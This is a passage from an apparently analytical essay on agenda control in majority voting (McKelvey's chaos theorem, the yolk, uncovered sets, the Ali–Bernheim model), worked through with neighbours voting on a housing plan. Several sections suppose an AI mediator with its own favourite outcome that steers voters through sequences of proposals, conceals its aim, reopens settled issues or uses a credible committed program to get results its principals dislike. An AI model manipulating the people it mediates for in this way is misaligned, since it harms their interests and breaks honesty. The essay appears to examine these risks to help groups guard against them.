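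*The Condorcet set* describes McKelvey's result more exactly, as showing that majority voting is almost always "globally indeterminate". The outcome depends on the order in which voters consider the plans as well as on their preferences. If one person controls that order and has a favourite plan, the outcome may be easy to predict. If many people make proposals, the theorem gives no reason to expect any particular plan, or to expect that the chosen plan will be extreme.

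William Riker, who led the Rochester programme where McKelvey took his doctorate, drew a stronger conclusion. In *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, written for a conference in Riker's honour, Fiorina and Shepsle (1980) associate him with the view that majority cycles leave politics without regularities, so that "anything can happen", or at least without regularities that an equilibrium model could explain. They argue that events can be predictable even when a model of them has no equilibrium. They imagine a committee whose decisions vary widely but always match the ideal point of whoever is in the chair. A theorist who knew who the chair was could predict every decision, even though the decisions would look chaotic to someone who considered only the members' preferences.

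This is a good reply to the claim that a science of politics is impossible, but it doesn't help the committee, whose decisions are predictable because the chair gets whatever he or she wants. Fiorina and Shepsle also mention experiments by Fiorina and Plott in which committees were free to cycle, but McKelvey's result did not appear to describe their behavior. That counts against the idea that groups drift into chaos by themselves, but it is weaker evidence about a determined agenda setter, who would steer the group along a path its members were unlikely to find by accident.

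Grofman argues that McKelvey's result doesn't mean setters can make virtually anything happen in practice, even when the group has no clear majority choice. His objection is compatible with the theorem, since a sequence of proposals can lead to an outcome even if no setter has enough votes, information and time to complete it.

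## The view that geometry and foresight keep outcomes near the centre

McKelvey's theorem does not specify how many votes a path across the map takes. Feld and colleagues worked out how far from the centre each vote can take a group. This distance depends on the size of the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every median line.

The yolk also limits what a setter can get from far-sighted voters if it has to announce all its proposals in advance. The setter can then only reach outcomes that it could have reached with myopic voters in two votes, however many proposals it makes. Both results guarantee outcomes close to the group's centre only if the yolk is small.

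### The yolk

If some plan is unbeaten, the yolk is a single point. Otherwise the yolk's radius, *r*, measures how far the group is from having an unbeaten plan.

The three neighbours' ideal points were (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6), in tens of homes and tens of percentage points. Their yolk is the circle that fits inside the triangle and touches all three sides. Its radius is about 1.76, and its centre is at about 118 homes with 58% below market rent. The default, 120 homes with 60%, was almost at the centre, at a distance *d* of about 0.34.

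In the earlier group of five, the yolk's radius was zero until Cara raised her preferred share from 60% to 70%. It then grew to about 2.2, counting one home or one percentage point as one unit. The three neighbours' yolk has a radius of 17.6 on the same scale, about eight times as large. McKelvey's theorem applies to both groups because neither has an unbeaten plan.

### How far one vote can move a group outward

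In any direction, a proposal can pass only if it stops short of the default's mirror image in a median line. If that line ran through the centre, the mirror image would be as far from the centre as the default is, a distance *d*. The line can miss the centre by up to *r*, which shifts the mirror image by up to 2*r*, so a proposal that passes is at most *d* + 2*r* from the centre. That proposal becomes the default for the next vote, so after *k* votes the group can be at most *d* + 2*kr* away.

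The table compares this limit with the four votes that left all three neighbours worse off.

| Votes | Plan | Distance from the centre | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 homes, 60% | 0.3 | |
| 1 | 139 homes, 79% | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 139 homes, 2% | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 197 homes, 60% | 7.9 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 4 homes, 60% | 11.4 | 14.4 |

The limit does little to keep the plan near the centre for these three people. After two votes, the plan was already further from the centre than the furthest ideal point, which is 4.6 units out.

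The group of five is much harder to lead away from the centre than the three neighbours. Each vote can move the group at most 4.5 homes or percentage points further out, so a setter who starts from Ann's plan needs at least nine votes to get 40 units from the centre, whereas two are enough with the three neighbours.

These limits assume that the setter knows everyone's preferences and that voters act on the smallest difference, so in practice each vote would usually move a group less. The voters' positions can also slow the setter down. For example, if three ideal points form an equilateral triangle and the default is at the centre, the formula allows a plan almost 4*r* away after two votes, but reaching it takes at least three.

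The proofs assume an odd number of voters who judge plans by straight-line distance. The paper reports a "strong intuition" that something similar holds for other preferences, but doesn't prove it.

### Why outward paths swing back and forth

To move the plan the full 2*r* further from the centre, the setter has to reflect the default across a median line on the far side of the yolk. The new plan lands on the opposite side of the map, 2(*d* + *r*) from the old one. If the default is 10*r* from the centre, the setter must move the plan by 22*r* to get it 2*r* further out, and the next such jump has to be 26*r*.

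The setter can't avoid this by pushing the plan straight outward. Once the default is outside the yolk, every proposal within a certain angle of the outward direction loses, wherever the individual voters are. The angle is small just outside the yolk and grows to 60 degrees on either side at a distance of 2*r* from the yolk's centre and 84 degrees at 10*r*. At that distance, a plan can get further out only by moving almost sideways or by jumping to the opposite side of the map.

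A cap on how much a plan can change between votes is therefore a serious obstacle. Feld and colleagues calculated its effect for a yolk with a radius of 1 and a cap of 6 units per vote.

| Default's distance from the centre | Furthest the next plan can be | Share of the gain possible without a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 100% |
| 3 | 4.58 | 79% |
| 5 | 6.08 | 54% |
| 10 | 10.58 | 29% |
| 15 | 15.40 | 20% |
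| 30 | 30.20 | 10% |

These figures follow from the earlier formula, in which a reflection adds 4*ab* to the square of the plan's distance from the centre. The jump is 2*a* long, and the median line's distance from the centre, *b*, is at most *r*, so the square rises by at most 2*r* times the length of the jump. With a radius of 1 and jumps capped at 6, the square rises by at most 12 per vote. Moving the plan from 2 units from the centre to 30 raises the square from 4 to 900, which takes at least 75 votes. Without the cap, it could take as few as 14.

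The same calculation works for the three neighbours. If each revision could move the plan by at most three units, such as 30 homes or 30 percentage points, it would take at least 13 votes instead of four to get as far out as the four-home plan. Feld and colleagues suspected that, with only two issues, such a cap would eventually stop outward movement altogether, but they did not try to prove it.

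A cap can be informal. People who ask for a revision usually expect it to resemble the last draft. That expectation is probably a stronger protection than the number of votes alone, at least where people can compare the two drafts.

### Moving inward is easy

A setter can move from any default outside the yolk to some plan inside it with one proposal. If the default is more than 2*r* from the centre, one proposal can reach the centre. Wherever the default is, the setter needs at most two votes to reach any plan closer to the centre than the default. These results hold for a yolk of any size.

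Feld and colleagues concluded that "strong centripetal forces" act on majority voting and that plausible agendas will probably end in the central area. That seems right if many people make proposals, or if the person making them has no favourite outcome. But a setter with a favourite can also use the easy inward moves. In the earlier example, the setter led the neighbours out to a plan for four homes to pass one for 50 homes with none below market rent, 8.9 units from the centre. Once a group is further out than the setter's favourite, the setter can always get it within two votes.

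The number of rounds of voting a mediator needs depends mostly on how far its favourite outcome is from the centre, measured in yolk radii. A mediator that wanted something extreme would have to lead the group through a long series of odd-looking plans, but one that wanted something a little off-centre might need only two or three rounds, even in a group with a fairly small yolk.

### What far-sighted voters accept from a fixed list

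Now suppose the setter must announce its whole list of proposals before voting starts. The default faces the first proposal, the winner faces the second, and so on. The voters are far-sighted and know enough about each other's preferences to work out which plans would beat which.

Voters can reason backwards from the last vote. A proposal is safe if, once it became the default, it would survive every later vote. The last proposal is safe because nothing comes after it. An earlier proposal is safe if it beats every safe proposal that follows. Unsafe proposals later on the list cannot replace it, because everyone can see that passing one would only lead to a safe proposal, which the earlier one beats.

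The default survives unless some safe proposal beats it, in which case the group ends up with the first safe proposal on the list. This is why far-sighted voters chose Y from the list Y, X, W in the earlier example. Y was safe and beat the default, while X was unsafe because it would lose to W.

Any outcome other than the default must therefore beat either the default or another plan that beats the default. If a plan does neither, the default *covers* it, which means that the default beats it and so does everything that beats the default. No fixed list of this kind can bring far-sighted voters to a plan that the default covers.

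Theorists take this as the main result of Shepsle and Weingast's *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), published as a journal article in 1984. Nicholas Miller had suggested in 1980 that far-sighted voting would restrain an agenda setter in roughly this way.

Apart from ties, the plans that the default doesn't cover are exactly those that a setter could reach from it in one or two votes with myopic voters. They are therefore at most *d* + 4*r* from the centre, as McKelvey noted in 1986. For the three neighbours, this limit is about 7.4. The four-home plan is 11.4 units from the centre and the setter's favourite, 50 homes, is 8.9, so no fixed list could lead far-sighted neighbours to either.

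The result also implies that far-sighted voters who face a fixed list never end up with a plan that all of them like less than the default, which was the worst thing that happened to the myopic neighbours. Suppose everyone likes plan A less than the default. Any majority that prefers another plan, B, to the default must also prefer B to A. The default therefore covers A, and the setter can't obtain A.

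They can still end up with a plan that most of them like less. Suppose the setter shares B's ideal point, 160 homes with 40% below market rent. The default covers that plan, so the setter can't get it exactly but can come close. It announces that the first vote will be between the default and a plan for 157 homes with 43%, and that the winner will then face a plan for 120 homes with 21%.

| Plan | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
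|---|---|---|---|
| 120 homes, 60% (the default) | 2.83 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| 157 homes, 43% | 5.71 | 0.42 | 8.06 |
| 120 homes, 21% | 2.76 | 4.43 | 8.15 |

If the default wins the first vote, A and B will replace it with the 21% plan in the second. C likes that plan slightly less than the one with 157 homes and 43%, so C joins B in voting for the 157 homes in both votes. The group adopts a plan that two of its three members like much less than the default.

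This list works because of C's foresight. A myopic C would have voted for the default in the first vote, and the group would have ended up with 120 homes and 21%. That outcome would have been slightly worse for C, much better for A, and far from what the setter wanted.

Shepsle and Weingast also used examples with three voters. Feld and colleagues understood them to think that the constraint was loose and that a setter could typically get an outcome at or near its favourite. Feld and colleagues replied that the constraint becomes much tighter with more voters, because the yolk is then usually smaller relative to the spread of opinion. In the group of five, for example, a fixed list starting from Ann's plan can take far-sighted voters at most about 11 units (homes or percentage points) from the centre, while the nearest ideal point other than Ann's is about 29 units away.

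### The uncovered set and its limits

The *uncovered set* contains every plan that no other plan covers. The centre of the yolk covers everything more than 4*r* away from it, so the whole uncovered set lies within that distance. *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games* (Miller and Godfrey, 2008) reports that in computer calculations the set usually extends only about 2*r* to 2.5*r* from the centre.

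Theorists took an interest in the uncovered set because very different procedures seemed to produce outcomes within it. In *Covering, Dominance, and Institution Free Properties of Social Change*, McKelvey (1983) showed that it contains the equilibrium outcomes of two candidates competing for a large electorate, of small committees whose members cooperate, and of far-sighted legislators whose agenda emerges from the process itself. He suggested that the choice of procedure may matter less than his chaos theorem had implied. Experimenters have since tested whether laboratory committees choose outcomes in the uncovered set.

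A mediator who writes every proposal has no competitors, so it needs only a plan that the default doesn't cover. If the default is far from the centre, that plan can be far outside the uncovered set. Far-sighted voters then have the problem Romer and Rosenthal described, in which a bad default makes bad proposals acceptable.

The rules for building the list also limit the setter. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, found that when every available option must appear on the list, some uncovered plans may be impossible to reach, which makes the setter weaker than the uncovered set suggests. If the default must come last, the setter can get no further than *d* + 2*r*, the limit for a single vote.

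*Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (Ordeshook and Schwartz, 1987) points out that the earlier results assume an amendment agenda, in which each vote is between two plans and the loser drops out. Committees and legislatures, including the US Congress, often use other kinds of agenda. A setter that can choose any type of agenda allowed by common parliamentary practice has more influence over far-sighted voters than Shepsle and Weingast's result implies. A group that wanted this protection from a mediator would therefore have to fix the form of the votes as well as the list of proposals.

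Foresight can also limit outcomes without a fixed list. *One-deviation principle and dynamic voting* (Vartiainen, 2012) models a process in which a majority can replace the default at any time and voting stops when no majority wants to continue. Voters judge each step by where it will finally lead, and their choices can depend on which plans they have already rejected. The possible outcomes all lie within a version of the uncovered set. This result doesn't apply when a mediator decides what to challenge the default with and when to stop, because in the model the majority makes those decisions.

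### How large the yolk is

The yolk tends to shrink as a group grows because new members on opposite sides of the centre balance each other. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1988), in *Centripetal forces in spatial voting*, proved that the yolk never grows when two people join and the line segment between their ideal points passes through it. If the two are on opposite sides of a median line, the line stays in place. If both are on the same side, the line moves towards them, but no further than the nearer one, so it still touches the yolk.

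Real newcomers don't arrive in balanced pairs, but drawing enough people from a balanced population has a similar effect. Tovey (2010), in *The almost surely shrinking yolk*, proved that the radius shrinks towards zero as a random sample grows, if the population has a true centre, a point that every median line passes through. This is consistent with his finding that large groups almost never have an unbeaten plan, because exact balance becomes less likely as a group grows, even though the imbalance gets smaller.

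Miller and Godfrey combine several sets of computer simulations, with ideal points scattered at random over a square with sides of 10 units. The last two columns of the table below apply the limits to the average radius, with the default at the centre.

| Voters | Average yolk radius | Fewest votes needed to reach the edge, myopic voters | Furthest a fixed list can reach, far-sighted voters |
|---|---|---|---|
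| 25 | 0.66 | 4 | 2.6 units |
| 51 | 0.52 | 5 | 2.1 units |
| 75 | 0.44 | 6 | 1.8 units |
| 701 to 1,001 | 0.175 | 15 | 0.7 units |
| 2,001 (one sample) | 0.10 | 25 | 0.4 units |

If opinions in the 435-member US House of Representatives were scattered like this, its yolk would have a radius between 0.175 and 0.44. A setter would need at least six successive votes, and perhaps as many as 15, to move the outcome from the centre to the edge. That may already be more votes than a legislature would tolerate on one bill.

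Legislators cluster by party, though, so random scatter is only a rough guide. Clustering can make the yolk smaller. Feld and colleagues proved in their 1988 paper that the yolk's radius never exceeds that of the smallest circle containing a majority of the ideal points, so the yolk must be small if one party has a majority and its members agree closely.

Clustering can also keep the yolk large however many people vote. Suppose 303 residents divide into three equal blocs, one at each of the ideal points of neighbours A, B and C. They have the same median lines as the three neighbours, and therefore the same yolk. Tovey showed more generally that, under fairly mild conditions, the yolk of a growing sample will not shrink to zero if the population has no true centre. So a mediator working with thousands of people could still have plenty of room to steer the outcome if they were split into three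 camps with no majority.

The number of issues may matter too. Feld and colleagues found that the yolk's interior can contain at most a quarter of the ideal points with two issues and a third with three, and that this maximum approaches a half as more issues are added. Only very unusual distributions of ideal points reach these limits, but the higher limits leave more room for a large yolk when a group negotiates over many issues at once.

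### Small groups

The simulations are much less reassuring about small groups. Miller and Godfrey found that the average radius begins to fall only above about seven voters. It was roughly four times as large in groups of three to 15 as in groups of several hundred. It also varied widely between small groups, because one person's opinion can shift many median lines.

The two groups of neighbours differ in this way. In the group of five, Bill and Cara almost balance each other across Ann's ideal point, and Dan and Eve balance exactly. In the group of three, nobody's ideal point is in the middle, and the yolk is close to the largest possible. Feld and colleagues proved that the yolk's radius is at most half the radius of the smallest circle around all the ideal points. For the three neighbours, that limit is 2.12 and the actual radius is 1.76. The radius reaches the limit only when the ideal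 points sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle.

The size of a group of three to seven members is therefore a poor guide to how well geometry protects it. Someone would have to find out what the members want and calculate the yolk. The calculation is no longer much of an obstacle, at least for two issues. *Computing the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games without Computing Median Lines* (Gudmundsson and Wong, 2019) gives a method that approximates the yolk as closely as desired, in a time that grows only slightly faster than the number of voters. Earlier methods had to list all the median lines that pass through two or more ideal points, and a large group can have a great many of these.

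An older shortcut for finding the yolk is less reliable for small groups. McKelvey originally claimed that the yolk was the smallest circle touching all the median lines that pass through two or more ideal points. Stone and Tovey showed in 1992 that this circle can differ from the true yolk, because another median line may lie outside it. McKelvey and Tovey proved in *Approximation of the Yolk by the LP Yolk* (1991) that the error disappears in large random samples.

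Hu and Bailey (2024) found that the shortcut can fail badly for small committees. In one of their examples, six voters have ideal points almost on a straight line, and the shortcut gives a radius close to zero when the true radius is 1. Errors like this can occur whenever the number of voters is even or there are three or more issues. With an odd number of voters and two issues, the true radius is at most twice the shortcut's result, so doubling that result gives a safe upper limit for *r*. But the shortcut can put the centre far from its true position, which makes it a poor way to measure *d*.

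## The view that a mediator who adapts each proposal escapes those limits

Far-sighted voters can end up with a plan that all of them like less than the default if the setter chooses each proposal after seeing the last vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows this in the formal model that most resembles repeated mediation. It never happens when such voters face a fixed list. The paper also finds that when a group decides three or more issues, a setter with enough rounds can nearly always get its favourite outcome, or something very close to it.

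The setter in their model has no vote. There is an odd number of voters, and everyone knows everyone else's preferences, including the setter's. The number of rounds is finite and known. In each round the setter proposes a plan to replace the current default, and the default after the last vote takes effect. Neither the setter nor the voters can commit in advance to what they will propose or how they will vote. The voters are far-sighted, and each votes as if their own vote will decide the outcome.

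### Four plans and three rounds

Their main example uses the four plans that far-sighted voters faced earlier as a fixed list. The default is Z.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | W | X | Y | Z |
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

All three voters prefer Z to W. With a fixed list, the setter can get X at best. It announces X followed by Y, and voters 1 and 2 accept X because rejecting it would lead to Y. A setter that adapts its proposals gets W in three rounds.

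In the last round, the setter will propose the plan it likes best among those that beat the default. That is Y if the default is Z, X if the default is Y, and W if the default is X. Suppose the setter proposes Y when two rounds remain and the default is Z. If the voters reject Y, they will get it anyway in the last round, but if they accept it, the setter will then replace it with X. Voters 1 and 2 prefer X to Y, so they vote for Y and the group ends up with X. The table gives the final outcome for each default and number of rounds.

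| Default | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Y | X | W |
| Y | X | W | W |
| X | W | W | W |
| W | W | W | W |

With three rounds left and Z as the default, the setter again proposes Y. Rejecting Y would leave two rounds and lead to X, while accepting it leads to W. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so Y passes.

| Round | Vote | Final outcome after a yes | Final outcome after a no | Votes for |
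|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y against Z | W | X | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | X against Y | W | X | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | W against X | W | X | 1 and 3 |

Voter 1 helps to pass Y in the first round and voter 3 helps to pass X in the second, although each is voting for their last choice. Neither is confused, because the real choice in every round is between W and X.

The voters keep Z, their current plan, only if they reject every proposal, but in the last round voters 2 and 3 would rather take Y. Voter 1 expects that and would join voter 2 one round earlier to get X instead. Voter 3, who likes X least, expects that too and settles for W at the start. Each pair does the best it can at the time, but the group ends up with W, which all three like less than Z.

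The setter could even propose W directly in the first round. Voters 1 and 3 both prefer Z to W, but they would vote for W because rejecting it would lead to X. Someone who saw only that vote would conclude that a majority preferred W to Z.

Myopic voters passed the same proposals, Y, X and W, so the setter can use this sequence whether all the voters look ahead or none do.

### When the setter gets its favourite

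The setter never gets stuck in the example because, for every plan except W, there is another plan that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. Ali and colleagues call this condition *manipulability*. Their main theorem assumes a finite number of plans and no ties in anyone's ranking. With *N* plans and at least *N* − 1 rounds, the setter gets its favourite from every possible default if and only if the condition holds.

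The proof repeats the reasoning above. Suppose a certain number of rounds would take the group to plan P. If the setter has one more round, a no in that round leads to P. The setter can therefore pass any proposal that leads to something a majority prefers to P, and it picks the one that leads to the outcome it likes best. Each extra round adds one improvement for the setter. With *N* plans, it can climb at most *N* − 1 places in its own ranking, so *N* − 1 rounds are enough. If the group starts at a plan that can't be improved in this way, it stays there, even if that plan isn't the setter's favourite.

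The outcome is the same if the first proposal to pass ends the process. In the example, the setter would then propose W first, and voters 1 and 3 would accept it to avoid X. This rule has no effect on the power of a setter that adapts its proposals, though it has a large effect when the list is fixed.

When plans can vary continuously, *N* − 1 is no longer a useful number. Under manipulability, for any margin, however small, there is a finite number of rounds that brings the setter within that margin of its best possible payoff, whatever the default. This is because each round can gain the setter at least some minimum amount while it is still outside the margin. Dividing the most it could gain by this minimum gives a sufficient number of rounds. But the minimum may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't specify its size.

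### Why three issues are almost always enough

Suppose the neighbours must settle three issues, so that each plan is a point in three dimensions instead of two. A line runs from the default to the setter's favourite, and a plane passes through the default at right angles to that line. A short sideways move along the plane barely increases the distance to the setter's favourite. If the favourite is 50 units away, a sideways move of one unit adds only 0.01 units. The setter can therefore offer a small sideways move that a majority wants, add an even smaller move towards its own favourite, and still end up closer to that favourite than the default was.

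Some majority will almost always want a sideways move. Within the plane, each voter has a favourite spot, as on a map with two issues. By Plott's result, the default could be unbeaten there only if the voters happened to balance around it. Ali and colleagues rule this out by assuming that no four ideal points, including the setter's, lie on one flat surface, so any line in the plane through the default passes through the favourite spots of at most two voters. If it passes through two, an odd number of voters remain, so one side of the line has more voters than the other. A small move towards the larger side, tilted slightly towards one of the two voters on the line, wins a majority.

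Four points chosen at random in a room almost never lie on one flat surface, so with three issues nearly every set of preferences can be manipulated. The same is true with more than three issues.

With two issues, the argument fails because sideways moves, those at right angles to the setter's direction, all lie along a single line. Voters' positions along that line always have a median, and if the default is at that median, no majority wants to move it sideways. With one issue, there are no sideways moves.

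For example, neighbour A wants 100 homes with 40% below market rent, B wants 160 with 40%, and C wants 100 with all of them below. The setter wants 50 homes with none below market rent. Every plan on the line between A's ideal point and the setter's is a dead end, because any proposal the setter prefers to it gets at most one vote. The ideal points of everyone who prefers a new plan to the current one lie on one side of the line halfway between the two plans, and the current plan lies on the other. A and the setter can't both prefer the new plan, because the current plan lies between their ideal points. B, C and the setter can't all prefer it either, because the current plan lies inside the triangle formed by their ideal points.

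If the neighbours start from 120 homes with 60% below market rent, the setter's best improvement is 80 homes with 60%, followed by 80 with 20% and then about 78 with 22% (if ties go the setter's way). That last plan is a dead end 3.6 units from the setter's favourite, so extra rounds make no difference. A fixed list could have reached the same plan, so adapting gains the setter nothing here. B and C still have reason to complain, since they end up more than eight units from their ideal points instead of about 4.5.

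Ali and colleagues work through a similar case in an appendix to their 2022 preprint. They note that manipulability with two issues always fails if the setter's ideal point is outside the area spanned by the voters' ideal points. A setter who wants something more extreme than the voters do therefore needs a third issue.

### Adding an issue that seemed settled

The third issue can be one on which the setter already has what it wants. Suppose the permitted plan includes 40 parking spaces, and A, B and the setter all want 40, but C wants 100. If proposals cannot change parking, the group stays at 78 homes with 22% below market rent. If the setter can combine parking with the other issues, it can make the proposals below. Ten spaces count as one unit of distance, like ten homes or ten percentage points.

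| Homes | Below market rent | Parking spaces | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Distance from setter | Prefer it to the previous plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 22% | 40 | 2.84 | 8.40 | 10.08 | 3.56 | |
| 80 | 17% | 47 | 3.13 | 8.35 | 10.05 | 3.52 | B and C |
| 81 | 16% | 40 | 3.06 | 8.26 | 10.50 | 3.49 | A and B |
| 77 | 20% | 40 | 3.05 | 8.54 | 10.26 | 3.36 | A and C |

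The setter adds seven parking spaces to win C's vote and removes them in the next round. After three votes, parking is back at 40, and the plan is closer to what the setter wants and further from all three neighbours' ideal points.

This works only because C disagrees with the others about parking. If all three neighbours also wanted 40 spaces, the four ideal points would lie on one flat surface and the extra issue wouldn't help. A group should therefore be wary if a mediator reopens an issue nobody had asked to change, particularly if its members disagree about it.

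The steps in the table bring the setter only 0.2 units closer, with almost 3.4 still to go. Better-chosen proposals might be faster, but the "sufficiently many" rounds in a theorem could easily be more than any group of neighbours would sit through.

### Sharing out money

The setter needs far fewer rounds when the group is dividing something like money. Suppose A, B and C have a fund of £100,000, and the setter wants all of it. By default, A gets £40,000, B £30,000, C £20,000 and the setter £10,000.

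| Rounds | A | B | C | Setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £40,000 | £30,000 | £20,000 | £10,000 |
| One | £0 | £30,000 | £20,000 | £50,000 |
| Two | £0 | £0 | £20,000 | £80,000 |
| Three | £0 | £0 | £0 | £100,000 |

With one round, the setter takes A's share, and B and C lose nothing by agreeing. With three rounds, A and B can see that they will get nothing even if they reject the first proposal, because the two remaining rounds are enough for the setter to take both their shares. They have no reason to vote no, and the setter doesn't need C's vote.

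If a proposal needs *q* votes out of *n*, each round can take everything from *n* − *q* people while the others agree. The number of rounds required is *n*/(*n* − *q*), rounded up, so three rounds are enough under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority. For example, three rounds are enough for a group of nine whether a proposal needs five votes or six.

The result depends on how people vote when both outcomes are equally good for them. Ali and colleagues assume that each voter always breaks the same tie in the same way. They also describe an equilibrium in which indifferent voters back the setter only in the last two rounds, so C keeps the £20,000 however many rounds there are. Real people who expected to get nothing might well vote no out of anger, which would protect C in much the same way.

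Attaching payments to any other decision turns it into a problem of this kind, as long as the setter also values money. The outcome can be wasteful as well as unfair. In one of the article's examples, the setter approves every public project, even those that cost more than they are worth, because the voters bear all the costs. Bernheim and colleagues had found something similar when people take turns to propose and the last proposer is effectively a dictator.

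An AI mediator may have no use for money. If it cared only about the building plan, the three-round result wouldn't apply directly. But it could still propose that B pay A and C to accept a plan slightly closer to its own favourite, so payments would probably increase its power in this case too.

### When the setter would rather commit

A setter that adapts can do worse than one with a fixed list. Ali and colleagues show this by changing some of the majorities in their four-plan example. The rankings below have the properties they describe. The setter still ranks the plans W, X, Y, Z, and the default is still Z.

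| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | X | Z | W | Y |
| Voter 2 | W | X | Y | Z |
| Voter 3 | Y | X | Z | W |

Manipulability fails because W no longer beats X, so the setter can't improve on X. If Z survives until the last round, the setter will propose X, the best outcome it can pass. The voters know this, and voters 1 and 3 prefer X to W, so they reject any proposal that would lead to W. The group gets X however many rounds there are.

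A setter with a fixed list could get W by announcing W first and Y second. Rejecting W would then lead to Y, and voters 1 and 2 prefer W to Y. The list works because it leaves out X, which would beat every other plan. A setter that adapts can't credibly leave out X, because everyone knows it would offer X in the end. This benefits the voters, because the setter can't withhold a good compromise.

A setter could gain even more by committing to a rule for choosing proposals. Suppose the setter has exactly five rounds and commits to making, in order, the five proposals that led the myopic neighbours through a plan for four homes to the setter's favourite of 50. It must repeat each proposal until it passes. A single rejection would then use up a round and leave the group with four homes, so far-sighted voters would be choosing between 50 homes and four in every round. A and B prefer 50 to four,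 so they would vote yes each time, although all three neighbours prefer the original plan to 50. With only two issues, the setter could not have got this outcome from far-sighted voters by adapting freely or by announcing a fixed list.

More generally, a setter who can commit to such a rule can get its favourite of all the plans that some chain of majority votes can reach. By McKelvey's theorem, those usually include every plan. A human mediator would find it hard to make this commitment believable, but an AI mediator might find it easier if the group could inspect the program that selects its proposals and knew that nobody would change it. Openness about how a mediator works is usually a safeguard, but here it would make the mediator's threat credible.

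The main theorems are the same in the preprint and the published article. In the preprint, Ali and colleagues stated that no strategy the setter could commit to would get it more than its favourite reachable plan, but in the published article they only conjecture this. Both versions have a slip in the proof sketch for three issues, where the voters on the larger side of the line should prefer the new plan to the old one.

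### Geometry still limits the pace

A mediator who chooses proposals in real time removes the protection that foresight gave voters against a fixed list, but the yolk still limits how far the group can move in a given number of rounds. In the model, each extra round leads to a final outcome that a majority likes at least as much as the outcome without that round, so the limit that Feld and colleagues derived for myopic voters, *d* + 2*kr* after *k* rounds, also applies here.

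Ali and colleagues stress that the setter gets its favourite even if the voters nearly agree and the setter wants something far outside their range. That is true if rounds are unlimited, but voters who nearly agree have a small yolk. If its radius is one unit and the setter wants a plan 40 units from the centre, the setter needs at least about 20 rounds. A limit of five or six rounds would therefore protect such a group, but would protect three people who disagree as widely as A, B and C much less.

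A limit on how much each draft can change would be less effective than against McKelvey's setter, who relied on large swings. With three or more issues, a setter can always find a small change that it and some majority both prefer, so it could lead myopic voters towards its favourite in small steps. This would take longer, but no single draft would look strange.

### What a mediated group would have to know

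The model assumes that "all preferences are commonly known", as Ali and colleagues put it in their slides. To vote as voters 1 and 3 do, people must know how everyone else ranks every plan, what the mediator wants, and which round is the last. Neighbours who have just met are unlikely to know each other's rankings, and a mediator with its own aim has good reason to hide that aim. The known deadline matters because the setter has much less power in open-ended bargaining.

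As in McKelvey's model, people must also act on very small differences. In each vote, including the first, far-sighted voters are choosing between the final outcome with one more round and the outcome without it. When there are many rounds and many possible plans, these outcomes barely differ. Someone even slightly attached to the original plan, or slightly unsure what would follow a no, could easily vote the other way.

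A setter who knows less isn't necessarily weaker. Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, studies a setter who keeps proposing until something passes, while each voter has private information about a shared situation that affects what they all want. When the voters are patient and have very precise information, the setter can do as well as if it knew everything, provided they are all equally well informed. If one voter is much better informed than the rest, the result depends on how far the voters' preferences differ. The first proposal to pass is final in this model, so it doesn't show what would happen if the mediator kept revising. *Propose or Vote* (2025) offers a possible defence, a procedure that uses a single round of voting to select the plan that beats all others. But it too assumes that everyone's favourite is public, and a group deciding several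 issues usually has no such plan.

Evidence from legislatures fits the theory but doesn't test it closely. Ali and colleagues cite work by Berry and Fowler, who found that the chairs of US congressional committees have disproportionate influence on policy, and by Fouirnaies, who found that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural authority. Almost any theory in which controlling the agenda is valuable would predict both findings.

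The assumption that voters can't make binding promises may be the least realistic for a small group. In the first four-plan example, voters 2 and 3 both prefer Y to W. If they agreed to pass Y and then reject everything else, they would get Y. Voter 2 would be tempted to break the agreement in the last round, when X is on offer, but might not want to let down a neighbour who would remember it. Ali and colleagues leave open how much such voting blocs would weaken the setter, and what happens when voters look ahead only part of the way. The setter wins both when everyone looks ahead and when nobody does, but they suspect that the outcome in between depends on the kind of foresight people have and on how much it varies among them.

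## How people with limited attention and foresight vote on successive proposals

Short foresight makes voters easier for an agenda setter to lead. People who judge each proposal on its own can't see where a sequence is heading, and McKelvey's paths depend on voters judging proposals this way. But busy people may also refuse to reopen an agreement for a tiny gain, and many of these paths consist of tiny gains. The setter's power therefore depends on the ways in which voters fall short of perfect rationality, as well as how far they do.

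Ali and colleagues left open what happens when only some voters look ahead. In their four-plan example, voters do much better in some of these cases.

### When only some people look ahead

The default in that example is Z, the setter wants W, and there are three rounds. Voter 1 ranks the plans Z, W, X, Y from best to worst, voter 2 ranks them X, Y, Z, W, and voter 3 ranks them Y, Z, W, X. Suppose some of the three voters are far-sighted and the rest are myopic, and the setter and the far-sighted voters know who is who. Working backwards from the last round gives these outcomes.

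| Who looks ahead | Final outcome |
|---|---|
| Nobody | W |
| Voter 1 | W |
| Voter 2 | X |
| Voter 3 | Y |
| Voters 1 and 2 | X |
| Voters 1 and 3 | W |
| Voters 2 and 3 | Y |
| Everyone | W |

The setter fails to get W in four of the eight cases, and extra rounds wouldn't change that. When only voter 3 looks ahead, they vote against Y, their favorite, in the first two rounds because the other two voters would replace it with X, and W would follow. In the last round nothing can replace Y, so voter 3 votes for it and it passes. Voter 2 can use the same tactic with X.

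Voter 3 needs a second no vote in the early rounds and gets it from voter 1, who is myopic and prefers Z to Y. If voter 1 looked ahead too, the setter would get W again. The tactic also requires a known last round, because if the mediator decides when voting stops, voter 3 can't tell when it is safe to accept Y.

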